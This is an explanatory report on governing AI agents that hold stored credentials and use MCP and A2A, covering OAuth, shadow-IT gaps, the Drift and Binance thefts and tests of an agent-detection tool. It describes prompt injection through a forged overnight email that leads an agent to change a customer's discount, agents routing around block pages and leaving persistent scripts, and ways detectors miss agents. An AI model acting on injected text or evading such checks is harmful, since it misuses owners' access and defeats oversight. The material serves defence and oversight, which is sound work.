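# Governing AI agents that hold stored credentials and connect through the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent Protocol

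## Agents, stored credentials and the two protocols

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out. Companies use agents to answer customers, update databases, write code and order supplies. Many agents store passwords, keys or tokens so that they can work without a person present. Agents can connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and to other agents through the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), both of which are open standards. Governing such agents means knowing which ones an organisation has and what each can reach, and being able to cut off an agent's access.

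### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. In an agent, the model's output can also be a request to run a tool, such as a mailbox search or a database query. The program around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts older systems that answered questions with agents that plan work in several steps, run code and use outside services with little human oversight.

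*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between what the model outputs, what the agent decides and what the agent does, which everyday talk about AI conflates. The distinction is useful because a model's mistaken output does no damage until the surrounding program turns it into a call that another system accepts. The other system accepts the call because the program presents a valid credential.

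### Stored credentials

A stored credential is a password, API key or token that an agent keeps and can use again without a person present. The common kinds differ mainly in how long they last.

| Credential | What it is | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The secret with which a person signs in | When someone changes it |
| API key | A long random string that a service issues to a program | When someone revokes it, or on an expiry date if the service sets one |
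| Access token | A short-lived pass to a service | Often after about an hour |
| Refresh token | A longer-lived token that a program exchanges for new access tokens | On expiry or revocation, as the issuing server decides |
| Service-account secret | The password or private key of an account that belongs to software and not to a person | When someone replaces it, or on expiry |

Access and refresh tokens come from OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to a service without sharing their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard's next version, uses a bank example to explain the four parties involved. A customer (the user) wants a financial management service (the client) to see her transactions. The client sends her to the bank's sign-in system (the authorization server), where she signs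 in and approves the request. The client receives a temporary code and exchanges it for an access token, which it presents to the system that holds the transactions (the resource server). The resource server checks the token and returns the data.

The customer's recorded permission is an OAuth grant. Its scope defines which data or actions the token covers. Here, the token allows reading transactions but not making payments.

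Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data had to store that person's password, typically in readable form. The password gave the application access to the whole account. The only way to revoke one application's access was to change the password, which cut off all the others too. An agent that stores a person's password today creates the same problems.

Access tokens expire quickly so that a leaked one does limited harm. When one expires, the client sends its refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token without involving the user. The server sets how long the refresh token lasts. Hardt and colleagues mention one possible policy that keeps extending the expiry date as long as the client uses the refresh token at least once every seven days. Under that policy, an agent that runs every night could keep its access until someone revoked it. A program can also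 get access tokens in its own name by presenting its own credentials to the authorization server, if this has been arranged in advance. Many service accounts work this way, with no user involved at any stage.

Access tokens are usually bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other possessor can. The client sends the token in a web request, and the resource server checks that it is valid, but this check can't distinguish the agent from a thief with a copy. Encryption protects the token as it crosses the network but doesn't protect a copy in a file. Most API keys work the same way. OAuth has extensions that tie a token to a cryptographic key in the client's possession, so that the token is useless without the key. A stolen refresh token can be slightly harder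 to use, since the authorization server may also require the client's own secret, but an agent often stores the two together.

Agents keep credentials in configuration files, environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), the operating system's password store or a dedicated secrets vault. If a supplier hosts the agent, the credentials are on the supplier's machines. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 attack campaign that used Agent Skills, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task requires them. The malicious packages reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected cloud credentials, package-manager tokens and keys for logging in to remote machines, from both developers' workstations and automated build machines. The installation count does not show how many working credentials the attackers obtained.

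### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to cut the number of custom connections between AI applications and tools. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take 200 connectors, one for each pair, but a shared protocol reduces that to 30 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents. An MCP client is the part of an agent application that connects to one server and calls its tools. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and a second when it connects to a server that reads local files. The application that contains the clients, called the host, also holds the permissions and the conversation. By design, a server receives only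 the information it needs and cannot see the rest of the conversation, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026).

Using a tool takes two requests:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and a specification of the inputs. The application merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue for the model.
2. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a tool call with the tool's name and the inputs. In the documentation's example, a call to a weather tool with "San Francisco" as the location returns a line of text with the temperature, wind and humidity. The application passes that text to the model, and the loop goes on.

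The model therefore reads text from the server at both steps, first the description and then the result. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model mistakes text it reads for an instruction.

Servers can be local or remote. The client starts a local server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. The server ordinarily runs with the rights of the user who started the application, so it can open any file that user can, whether or not its tools need it. A remote server runs elsewhere, typically serves many clients and receives each message as an ordinary web request (an HTTP POST). The request can carry an API key or a bearer token, and the documentation recommends OAuth for obtaining tokens. Stored credentials are a normal part of this design. For example, the list of changes in the July 2026 version includes a rule that clients must file each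 saved client credential under the authorization server that issued it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP is already in wide use. The announcement of the same version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of agents must be far lower. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a more tangible figure of more than 950 MCP servers in the company's own directory for its Claude models.

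### The Agent2Agent Protocol

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The protocol lets one agent hand work to another, often at a different company.

The exchange begins with an Agent Card, a document that lists an agent's identity, skills, address and sign-in requirements. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, so that any client can find it (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Cards can also come from a registry or from the client's own settings. The client agent reads the card, signs in by one of the methods it lists and sends a message. For a simple request, the remote agent may reply at once. Otherwise it opens a task, which has an identifier, a history and a state such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". The remote agent can pause the task to request more information or a further sign-in. It returns finished work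 as an artifact, such as a document or a set of figures.

A task may take seconds or days. The client can check on it at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or give the remote agent a web address to send them to.

Throughout, the client sees the card, the messages, the task's state and the results, but not the remote agent's model, memory, tools or plans. The A2A specification calls this principle "Opaque Execution". It lets companies cooperate without opening their systems to each other, but it also means that the client cannot verify what the remote agent does with the data it receives, as Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABREAK*.

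### How the two fit together

The A2A project recommends using MCP for tools and A2A for agents. One job often involves both. For example, an agent might look up an order through an MCP server, then pass part of the work over A2A to a supplier's agent, which may call MCP servers of its own. Lotfi and colleagues describe MCP servers as subordinate tools under the host's full control and A2A agents as independent peers. That description fits a local server whose code the company has read, but it overstates the host's control over a remote one. The host decides which calls to send, but the remote server's operator decides what happens to them, and the host can inspect that server no better than it can inspect a remote agent.

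Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP when the Agentic AI Foundation began in December 2025. Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced A2A's transfer to the new foundation on 17 August 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation has more than 250 members, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). It looks after the specifications, but each organisation that uses the protocols still decides which servers and agents to trust.

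### An invented example

At a hypothetical company with 1,000 staff, an employee in sales operations has set up an agent that prepares quotes for customers. It runs in the background under her account, on an office workstation that stays on overnight, and a scheduler starts it every hour. The IT department has no record of it.

The agent holds two stored credentials. One is a refresh token for the employee's mailbox, scoped to reading and sending mail. The other is an API key for the customer database, which can read and change every customer record and has no expiry date. The agent also uses two MCP servers. One is a remote server that the mail provider operates. The other runs locally on the workstation and uses the API key to query the database. When a customer wants something the company does not stock, the agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote over A2A.

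The employee entered her password and confirmed the sign-in on her phone once, on the day she approved the mail grant. At 3 a.m., with nobody logged in, the agent can:

- exchange the refresh token for a new access token, and repeat this each time the access token expires;
- read every message in the mailbox, including any that arrived during the night with text that the model might mistake for an instruction;
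- send mail from the employee's address to customers, colleagues or strangers;
- copy the whole customer database, or change the records in it;
- open a task with the supplier's agent, answer its follow-up questions and include customer details in the answers;
- through the local server, if its tools allow it, read and alter files on the workstation that the employee's account can open.

The two credentials do not directly open the payroll system or the company's bank account, but access to the mailbox may still provide a way in, because many services send password-reset links by email. MCP lets a server ask the user for confirmation during a call, but support for this is optional, and nobody is at the workstation at 3 a.m. to answer.

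## Why procedures for shadow IT miss these agents

The sales-operations agent in the invented example is an unapproved agent, one that runs in an organisation without being registered or allowed. Most IT departments would handle it as shadow IT, meaning hardware, software or services that staff use without the department's approval. The usual procedure for shadow IT works well for the file-sharing sites and project planners that companies devised it for, but it suits agents badly. This is mainly because it involves examining products, while the danger of an agent comes largely from its credentials and what it does with them.

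### The usual procedure

A typical procedure has four steps:

1. The IT department looks for applications it does not recognise. It searches records of web traffic and the inventories that list the programs on each company computer.
2. It compares the names it finds, such as web domains and software publishers, with a catalogue of known products.
3. It rates each product. The rating depends on matters such as who the supplier is, where it stores data and which security certificates it holds.
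4. It approves the product or blocks it, often with an approved alternative for the staff who were using it.

Procedures for shadow IT only work once a company has found the unapproved system. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study that followed 27 such systems after companies had found them. The companies phased some out, replaced others, and kept the rest under the management of either the IT department or the business unit. Even with ordinary software, chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT they have, according to a review of 107 studies that the paper also cites.

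The procedure also assumes that the tool has a product name, that a person operates it, that the main risk is that company data will leave, and that the matter is settled once the IT department has approved or blocked the product. These assumptions are reasonable for a file-sharing site. They were still fairly reasonable for early unapproved AI use, when employees pasted text into a chatbot's web page and network controls could detect it.

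### No product name

Suppose the employee built her agent as a Python script of a few dozen lines. The script has no installer, so the software inventory shows nothing new, just the Python installation that the IT department approved years ago for the finance team. The traffic records show connections to a mail provider, a supplier and a company that sells access to language models. The first two are ordinary business contacts, and the third looks ordinary too if her employer has already approved a product that uses the same models.

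The connection to the model may not be visible. Canale and Soulis, who built a detector for agents on Windows computers, describe several routes that hide it. An agent can reach its model through an aggregator, which resells many providers' models from one address, or through a relay with an unfamiliar domain name. It can also use a model that runs on the same computer, so the connection creates no outside traffic.

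An inventory of product names can also miss agents added to software already in use. Muncaster (2026), in *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds*, quotes Ofer Klein, chief executive of the AI security vendor Reco, on agents embedded in other applications, which use permissions and OAuth grants already in place. If the supplier of the customer database switches on such an agent in an update, the database's inventory entry stays the same.

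### Nobody at the keyboard

Many controls on shadow IT are messages to a person. An employee who opens a blocked site sees a page that explains the policy and names the approved alternative. When the sales-operations agent tries to open the site at 3 a.m., it receives the same page as the result of a tool call, and the model processes it as more text. The agent may then try another way to finish the task. *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats* (Ward, 2026) describes this ability to solve problems without a person as the main reason unapproved agents are a greater threat than earlier shadow IT.

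Sign-in checks fail for a similar reason. The employee signed in once, and the agent has used the refresh token to keep its access since then. The mail provider logs every message under her account, so if a customer complains about an email sent at 3 a.m., anyone checking the records would naturally conclude that she wrote it.

The agent also keeps running every hour until someone stops the scheduler, even if its owner has lost interest in it. By contrast, when staff lose interest in a file-sharing site, they stop uploading files, though old ones may stay there. If the employee leaves the company, disabling her account will normally end the agent's mail access. But the API key for the customer database is not tied to her account and will still work for anyone who has a copy.

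### Damage without a leak

Companies usually worry that shadow IT will leak data, so they rate suppliers on how they store it and use data-loss prevention tools to scan outgoing traffic for things like customer lists and card numbers. Agents pose this risk too. The sales-operations agent sends customer details to a model provider and sometimes to a supplier, but it can also change things.

A message could arrive overnight from someone posing as a buyer at an existing customer. The sender asks about delivery and adds that the account now has a 40% discount and that the customer record needs updating. If the model treats this as an instruction, the agent uses its API key to change the record and then prepares a quote at the new price. A scanner that looks for stolen data would find nothing to report, because the only thing that leaves the company is a quote to a customer, and sending quotes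 is the agent's job.

Agents now commonly use tools that change something outside the agent. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which such tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Two-thirds of the tools analyzed were for software development, so the share in a sales office could be quite different.

An agent that leaks data may do so through an approved channel. It could email a copy of the customer database as an attachment, from the employee's real address and through the company's own mail provider. Some scanners would catch a large attachment, but they would have more trouble with fifty short emails that each contained a few customers' details.

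### What an approval covers

Suppose the employee reports her agent, and the IT department approves it after reviewing the script, two credentials and two MCP servers. The agent gets its list of tools from those servers while it runs, so the mail provider could add a tool at any time after the approval. A tool that forwarded every message matching a search would need no new permission, because the mail token already covers reading and sending.

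The employee can also add a third server herself, usually by editing a configuration file. Muncaster reports that Reco examined 500 publicly available MCP servers and found that exactly half could run shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system. More than eight in ten could read or write local files, and about three-quarters could connect to outside addresses. A server for programmers may well need all of these functions, but adding such a server to an agent that reads strangers' emails creates a risk that the reviewer never considered.

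Even on the day of approval, a product rating leaves out most of what determines an agent's risk, including what its credentials allow it to do. Two employees may run the same approved agent under a single catalogue entry, one with a key that can only read a test database and the other with a key that can change every customer record.

An agent can also write programs. If the employee asks it to check a supplier's prices every night, it may write a small script, save the API key in it and add it to the scheduler. Nobody has reviewed that script, and it will keep running after IT removes the agent.

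### How automations could multiply

Canale and Soulis argue that agents could change how fast shadow IT grows because they leave behind what the paper calls artifacts, such as scripts, automations, integrations and MCP servers. Some artifacts are themselves agentic, such as an automation that calls a language model, and could create more artifacts without human involvement.

Their starting point is a simple model of ordinary shadow IT. Each month employees bring in some unapproved tools, and a fixed share of the existing tools disappears. Once everyone who wants such tools has them, arrivals and removals balance and the total levels off. In the version with agents, existing artifacts add to the total as well:

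X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ)X(t) + ρA(t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X(t) | The number of unapproved artifacts in month t |
| A(t) | The number of employees who use an unapproved agent in month t |
| ρ (rho) | The number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month |
| δ (delta) | The share of artifacts that disappears each month, because the organisation retires them or people abandon them |
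| φ (phi) | The share of artifacts that are agentic |
| σ (sigma) | The number of new artifacts that each agentic artifact creates per month without a person |

If σφ is larger than δ, artifacts create new ones faster than old ones disappear, and the total grows without limit even after the number of agent users stops rising. If σφ is smaller, the total levels off.

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with δ = 0.05, σφ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5. A σφ of 0.10 could mean that one artifact in five is agentic and that each of these creates a new artifact every two months. The factor in brackets is then 1 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.05, so even if employees add nothing, the existing stock grows by 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months.

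If δ rises to 0.15, the factor falls to 0.95 and the stock levels off when removals equal additions. For N employees who all use agents, that happens when δX = σφX + ρN, so X = ρN/(δ − σφ). With these values, X/N is 0.5/0.05, or 10 artifacts per employee.

The two cases take time to diverge. The table shows the equation's results for Canale and Soulis's adoption curve, in which 70% of employees use an unapproved agent after one year and 91% after two.

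| Time from the start | Artifacts per employee, δ = 0.05 | Artifacts per employee, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 years | 28 | 7.0 |
| 5 years | 112 | 9.1 |
| Eventually | No limit | 10 |

Ten artifacts per employee is still ten times the level that Canale and Soulis give for ordinary shadow IT. The invented company would have 10,000 artifacts. Each month, 1,500 would disappear, employees would create 500, and existing artifacts would create another 1,000. No IT department could review that many one at a time. Canale and Soulis therefore treat retirement as one of several ways to reduce the number. Approved alternatives would reduce A, for example, and limits on which MCP servers staff may use would reduce ρ and σ.

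Canale and Soulis call all these values illustrative and know of no measurement of σ. They do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold today. Their model omits limits on growth, such as computing budgets or a shortage of useful tasks, so unlimited growth is a result of how they built it. It also counts a script that renames files the same as one that holds a database key.

The model may be too optimistic because it treats abandonment as removal. That makes sense for a tool that does nothing until someone opens it, but a forgotten script on a scheduler keeps running and keeps its key. For artifacts like this, δ depends almost entirely on discovery, and a search for product names will rarely find them.

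### Two thefts through approved tools

The clearest evidence against the fourth assumption is two large thefts in which the weak point was a tool the victims had chosen to use.

The first involved Drift, a website chatbot from the sales-software firm Salesloft. The Hacker News (2025) describes it as an AI chat agent. Customers connected Drift to their other systems, often the customer database Salesforce, and Drift stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. According to the news site The Record, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

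According to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service. Tokens for a separate Drift email integration also gave the intruder access to a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

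Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. The true number probably lies between the two, since not every company that loses data announces it.

Drift would have passed a shadow-IT procedure easily because it had a name, an established supplier and a listing in Salesforce's own marketplace. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid. A useful review would have had to cover where Drift kept its customers' tokens and how well it protected them. This was hard to find out even after the theft. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

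The second theft was much larger. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) and Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, both summarise Binance's initial account:

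- In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code as an "assignment" for a fake job interview.
- On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers. One of these held a token for deploying software containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.
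- On 29 October, the hackers used stolen credentials, from the other wallet engineer's computer, to deploy a container and start the theft.

The first transfers took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours later. Reuters reports that during the attack Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations, which slowed its response.

The AI tool was Binance's own, so a search for unapproved software would probably not have flagged it. Binance had encouraged its staff to use such tools, and in a 2026 text it reported adoption of about 72% for one, Clawbot, and 57% for another, Hexa. Neither Reuters nor Muncaster identifies the tool the hackers used or explains how it got them into the other computers. It may have held credentials for those machines or had permission to run commands on them. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the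 controls were at least part of the problem.

### How common unapproved agents are

Two cases show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Most of the available figures on its scale come from companies that sell a remedy.

The most detailed figures from 2026 are Reco's. In a report that Muncaster summarised in August, Reco found that 80% of AI tools operate without IT oversight and estimated that smaller firms have 414 unapproved AI tools for every 1,000 employees. The invented company would have about 400 such tools, but not all of them would be agents, because the count also includes chatbots and writing assistants.

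Reco sells software for controlling such tools, and its figures come partly from its own platform. Its customers may have more unapproved tools than other companies, or may just worry about them more. Muncaster also describes the platform data as coming from large enterprises, so the basis of the estimate for smaller firms is unclear. Reco reports that 62% of agents combine command execution, file access and outside connections, but only half of its 500 MCP servers could run shell commands. The two figures must come from different samples or use different definitions.

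Other vendors' figures support the same conclusion. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. The same vendor reports that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in their organisations. Developers install far more of these tools than most staff do, so the first figure is weak evidence about a sales department. Ward cites a survey of executives by the cloud-software company Nutanix, in which 87% agreed that unapproved AI creates business risk. The survey measured opinion, and Ward gives no sample size.

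There is less evidence of actual harm. The closest figures come from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis also cite. One in five of the breached organisations reported a breach that involved unapproved AI, and only 37% had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved uses of it. IBM sells security services, and the study does not separate agents from chatbots. Reco counted 637 published vulnerabilities in agents and language-model tools, 525 of them from the previous 18 months. But a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has, and the count rises when more researchers look for flaws.

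On this evidence, it is safe to assume that a company of 1,000 people has unapproved AI tools, and a few of them are probably agents with stored credentials. The number of those agents that have caused damage is unknown.

### The objection that agents only inherit risk

Some security writers think agents are less new than this implies. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, relays a milder version from a Forbes article, which recommends treating an agent as a privileged user and calls the result "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form".

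There are good reasons for this view. The sales-operations employee could already read her mailbox, change every customer record and write to the supplier, even at 3 a.m. Administrators ran scheduled scripts containing passwords long before language models existed. The Drift attackers stole tokens, and Larsen and colleagues describe no prompt injection or model error. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said the company's AI tool was the only new element. The other elements were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which required a model. Narrower permissions and shorter-lived tokens would have limited the damage in both cases, and security teams have recommended them for years.

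The view is weaker on how an agent uses its access. An ordinary script with the same two credentials might copy new orders from the mailbox into the database. Unless the script has a bug, a stranger's email cannot make it do anything else. The agent's model chooses an action after reading the email, so anyone who can write to the employee has some chance of influencing what the agent does with the customer database. Previously, that stranger would have had to persuade a person. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. The term dates from the 1980s, but few earlier programs accepted instructions in ordinary prose from any sender.

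The employee has permission to change every customer record but changes perhaps a dozen a day. Such excess permissions are common, and they often do little harm while a person has to click through each change. An agent with the same permissions could change every record in a night. Each new MCP server also adds to what the agent can do, and each script with a copied key adds another place from which the key can be stolen.

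Cosgrove's argument therefore holds for the source of most of the damage, which is access that was too broad or lasted too long, but it holds less well for how someone can trigger that damage. It does not justify the shadow-IT procedure in either case, because if the risk comes from inherited access, a company should begin with the access. The IT department would do better to start with the mail provider's list of OAuth grants and the customer database's list of API keys than with any catalogue of products, because the sales-operations agent depends on an entry in each list, whatever its script is called.

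## Finding agents on staff computers

The customer database's list of API keys may show that a program used the employee's key last night, but not which program it was or which computers hold a copy of the key. To find out, the IT department has to examine the computers, along with the cloud and network records that the next section covers.

The search has six steps:

1. List the installed software, including extensions for browsers and code editors and the packages that developers add from the command line.
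2. List the running processes, with the user, the starting command and the parent process of each.
3. List the open network connections, match each one to a process, and pick out those that lead to a language-model service.
4. Read the configuration files in which agents record their MCP servers, and any settings that give the address of a model.
5. Read the traces of past use, such as Windows' records of recently run programs and the dates on agents' history folders.
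6. Combine everything about one tool and one user into a single entry.

Without the last step, one coding agent could appear separately as an editor extension, a process and a connection. Microsoft Defender, security software for company computers, groups its results similarly. If one person runs the coding agent Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer, Defender lists one agent.

The configuration files in step 4 are especially useful because they show what an agent can reach even when it isn't running. Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each list their MCP servers in a known file in the user's profile. An entry typically gives the server's name and either its web address or the command that starts it. Many agents also read such files in project folders, so a search of the profile alone will miss some servers.

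### Six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a Windows computer into six layers. The table shows what they found in each layer for Claude Code and for a short Python agent they wrote.

| Layer | What it covers | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A program's name, location and publisher | Its own program file in a known location | Only the general Python program |
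| Runtime | Commands, parent and child processes, loaded modules | Started two command shells | Started a command shell |
| Network | Open connections and the services at the other end | Connected to Anthropic's model service | Connected to Anthropic's model service |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions and packages | An editor extension, a package and a launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings, MCP server lists, names of key variables | Configuration and data folders | Nothing |
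| History | Traces of past use | Recent activity in its history folder | Nothing of its own |

The home-made agent shows up in only two layers because nobody installed it and it has no name of its own. Some scripts also leave evidence in a third layer, configuration, for example when they read an API key or a model's address from an environment variable.

The sales-operations agent would look much the same. While it runs, a Python process starts the local MCP server as a second process and connects to a model provider. Both signs disappear when the run ends, perhaps leaving at most an environment variable with a suggestive name until it runs again the next hour. Windows may record that Python ran, but that alone doesn't indicate an agent.

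### Inventories, telemetry and Microsoft Defender

A software inventory covers the identity and installation layers. Security products build one from the disk and from Windows' list of installed programs, and refresh it every few hours. The inventory is an easy way to find Claude Desktop or Cursor, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses them, and it will not find the sales-operations agent.

Continuous telemetry records events as they happen. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can log each new process, network connection and domain name lookup, along with the process responsible. A company could then search for any process that looked up a model provider's address and then started a command shell. This would catch a script that ran for only five seconds, which an hourly scan would almost certainly miss. But the company has to collect and store a very large number of events, and the log does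 not include configuration files or software that nobody has started. Canale and Soulis recommend telemetry as a complement to scanning but did not test it.

Microsoft has quickly expanded its own discovery of local agents. In June 2026 it described a first version that covered more than 20 agents. According to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), the feature left preview on 29 October for Windows and macOS, supporting more than 50 agents and MCP servers. Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) quotes a figure of more than 60 agents from Microsoft's Ignite conference on 17 November, but that figure also includes discovery through a network service that is still in preview.

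Microsoft Defender identifies supported agents by observing their activity on the computer. For each agent, it lists the version, user, device and known MCP servers, and whether the agent has a setting that approves its actions automatically. Analysts can also trace what the computer's users can reach, such as a database that the company has marked as critical. The feature requires a Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence. Digital Matters found no confirmation from Microsoft that it works with Business Premium, a common package for smaller companies.

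Defender is the obvious place to start for a company that already has the licence, because it needs no extra software. Its main weakness is that it works from a list of named products. Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in the vendor documentation for detecting agents that are not products, so Defender would probably miss the sales-operations agent. However, it keeps searchable records of processes and connections, so an analyst could write a search for home-made agents.

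### The behavioural twin

Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour, such as a word processor starting a command shell. The same approach looks promising for finding home-made agents, which keep a connection to a remote service and run commands. A simple rule could flag any Python or similar process that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell.

Ordinary software does this too. When a developer installs a package with npm, a standard JavaScript tool, npm downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run installation scripts in a shell. Code editors and administrators' scripts behave similarly.

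Canale and Soulis put the problem formally. They describe a running program *p* by two sets of features:

- β(p), its behaviour: the tree of processes, the kinds of commands, and the number and timing of its connections;
- ι(p), its identity: the names of the software and of the remote services it uses.

Two programs are behavioural twins if their observed behaviour is the same but only one is an agent. For example, an agent might contact a model every five seconds and pass commands to a shell. Its twin is the same script, except that it contacts a public index of software packages instead of a model. A detector that uses only behaviour, and not the destination of the connections, must give the same answer for both, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin.

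This follows from the definitions, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. How much it matters in practice depends on how many real programs are close to being twins. Real agents behave in ways that a better detector could use. For instance, many models send their answers in a stream of small pieces, and an agent often runs a command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis cite research that identified agents from the size and timing of encrypted network traffic, with a score of 0.866 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. That method needs equipment on the network path and doesn't reveal which process or user was responsible. The argument therefore shows that simple rules about processes and connections fail, but it doesn't rule out more sophisticated ones.

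A detector that also uses identity can tell an agent from a program that behaves like one. It can check whether a process is connected to a known model service and, if so, whether it has started a shell. The connection alone isn't enough, because an ordinary chat program has one too.

### How Agent Detector works

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program designed to run every hour with full system rights. Each scan compares information that Windows already holds with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services.

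The hardest part is identifying the service at the other end of a connection. Windows lists the numerical address of each connection but not the name. Many model providers use content-delivery networks, whose servers also handle traffic for unrelated websites, so the address alone proves little. Agent Detector has two ways around this:

- It searches Windows' temporary store of recent name lookups. If the computer recently looked up a model provider and got that address, the connection probably leads to that provider.
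- It checks the address against ranges that a provider reserves for its own model service. Anthropic publishes such ranges.

The scan then produces one finding for each tool and user, with the evidence attached. Each finding lists the tool's status (active, recently used, installed, or left over from an earlier installation) and a confidence level. A connection to a reserved address is enough for medium confidence. A connection identified from a recent name lookup gets low confidence unless the process has also started a shell or another script interpreter, such as Python. The sales-operations agent could meet that condition without opening a shell, because its local MCP server may run in Python.

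### What the test found

The test used one Windows laptop and 24 main cases, each repeated five times with ordinary user rights:

- 12 synthetic agents, written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. They used various model providers, an intermediary service and a simulated local model, and one controlled a web browser.
- 3 AI components that were not agents: a process with a module for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a program that called a model but had no tools.
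- 9 benign workloads: three behavioural twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited a setting with a model's address.

Most of the agents contacted a real service every five seconds with an invalid key, so no model responded. They also kept a shell open and sent it harmless commands. Canale and Soulis let each case settle for eight seconds and then observed it for 24 seconds. Agent Detector scanned three times in that period, while three simpler detectors checked about once a second. A case counted as detected if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

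| Detector | Agents detected, of 12 | AI components flagged, of 3 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Any process with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the npm installation. They missed the agent with a local model, which had no outside connection, and the one that used a browser instead of a shell. Among the laptop's own software, the broader rule flagged a real coding agent, but also the Visual Studio Code editor and Windows Explorer.

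Agent Detector's perfect score leaves wide uncertainty about its error rates because the test covered only 12 agents and nine benign workloads. A detector with a true detection rate of *p* would find all 12 agents with probability p¹². Setting this to 0.025, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, gives p = 0.74, so a detector that misses about a quarter of such agents could still have found all 12. For a false-alarm rate of *q*, the same calculation is (1 − q)⁹ = 0.025, which gives q = 0.34, so the result is also compatible with a detector that flags about a third of benign workloads.

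Four alarms in nine give the behavioural rules a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 79%, which overlaps with Agent Detector's. Both intervals also depend on the cases being random samples, but Canale and Soulis chose them, and a test with more twins would have made the behavioural rules look worse. The test does show that those rules fail on twins and that checking the remote service can fix this.

There are other reasons to discount the score:

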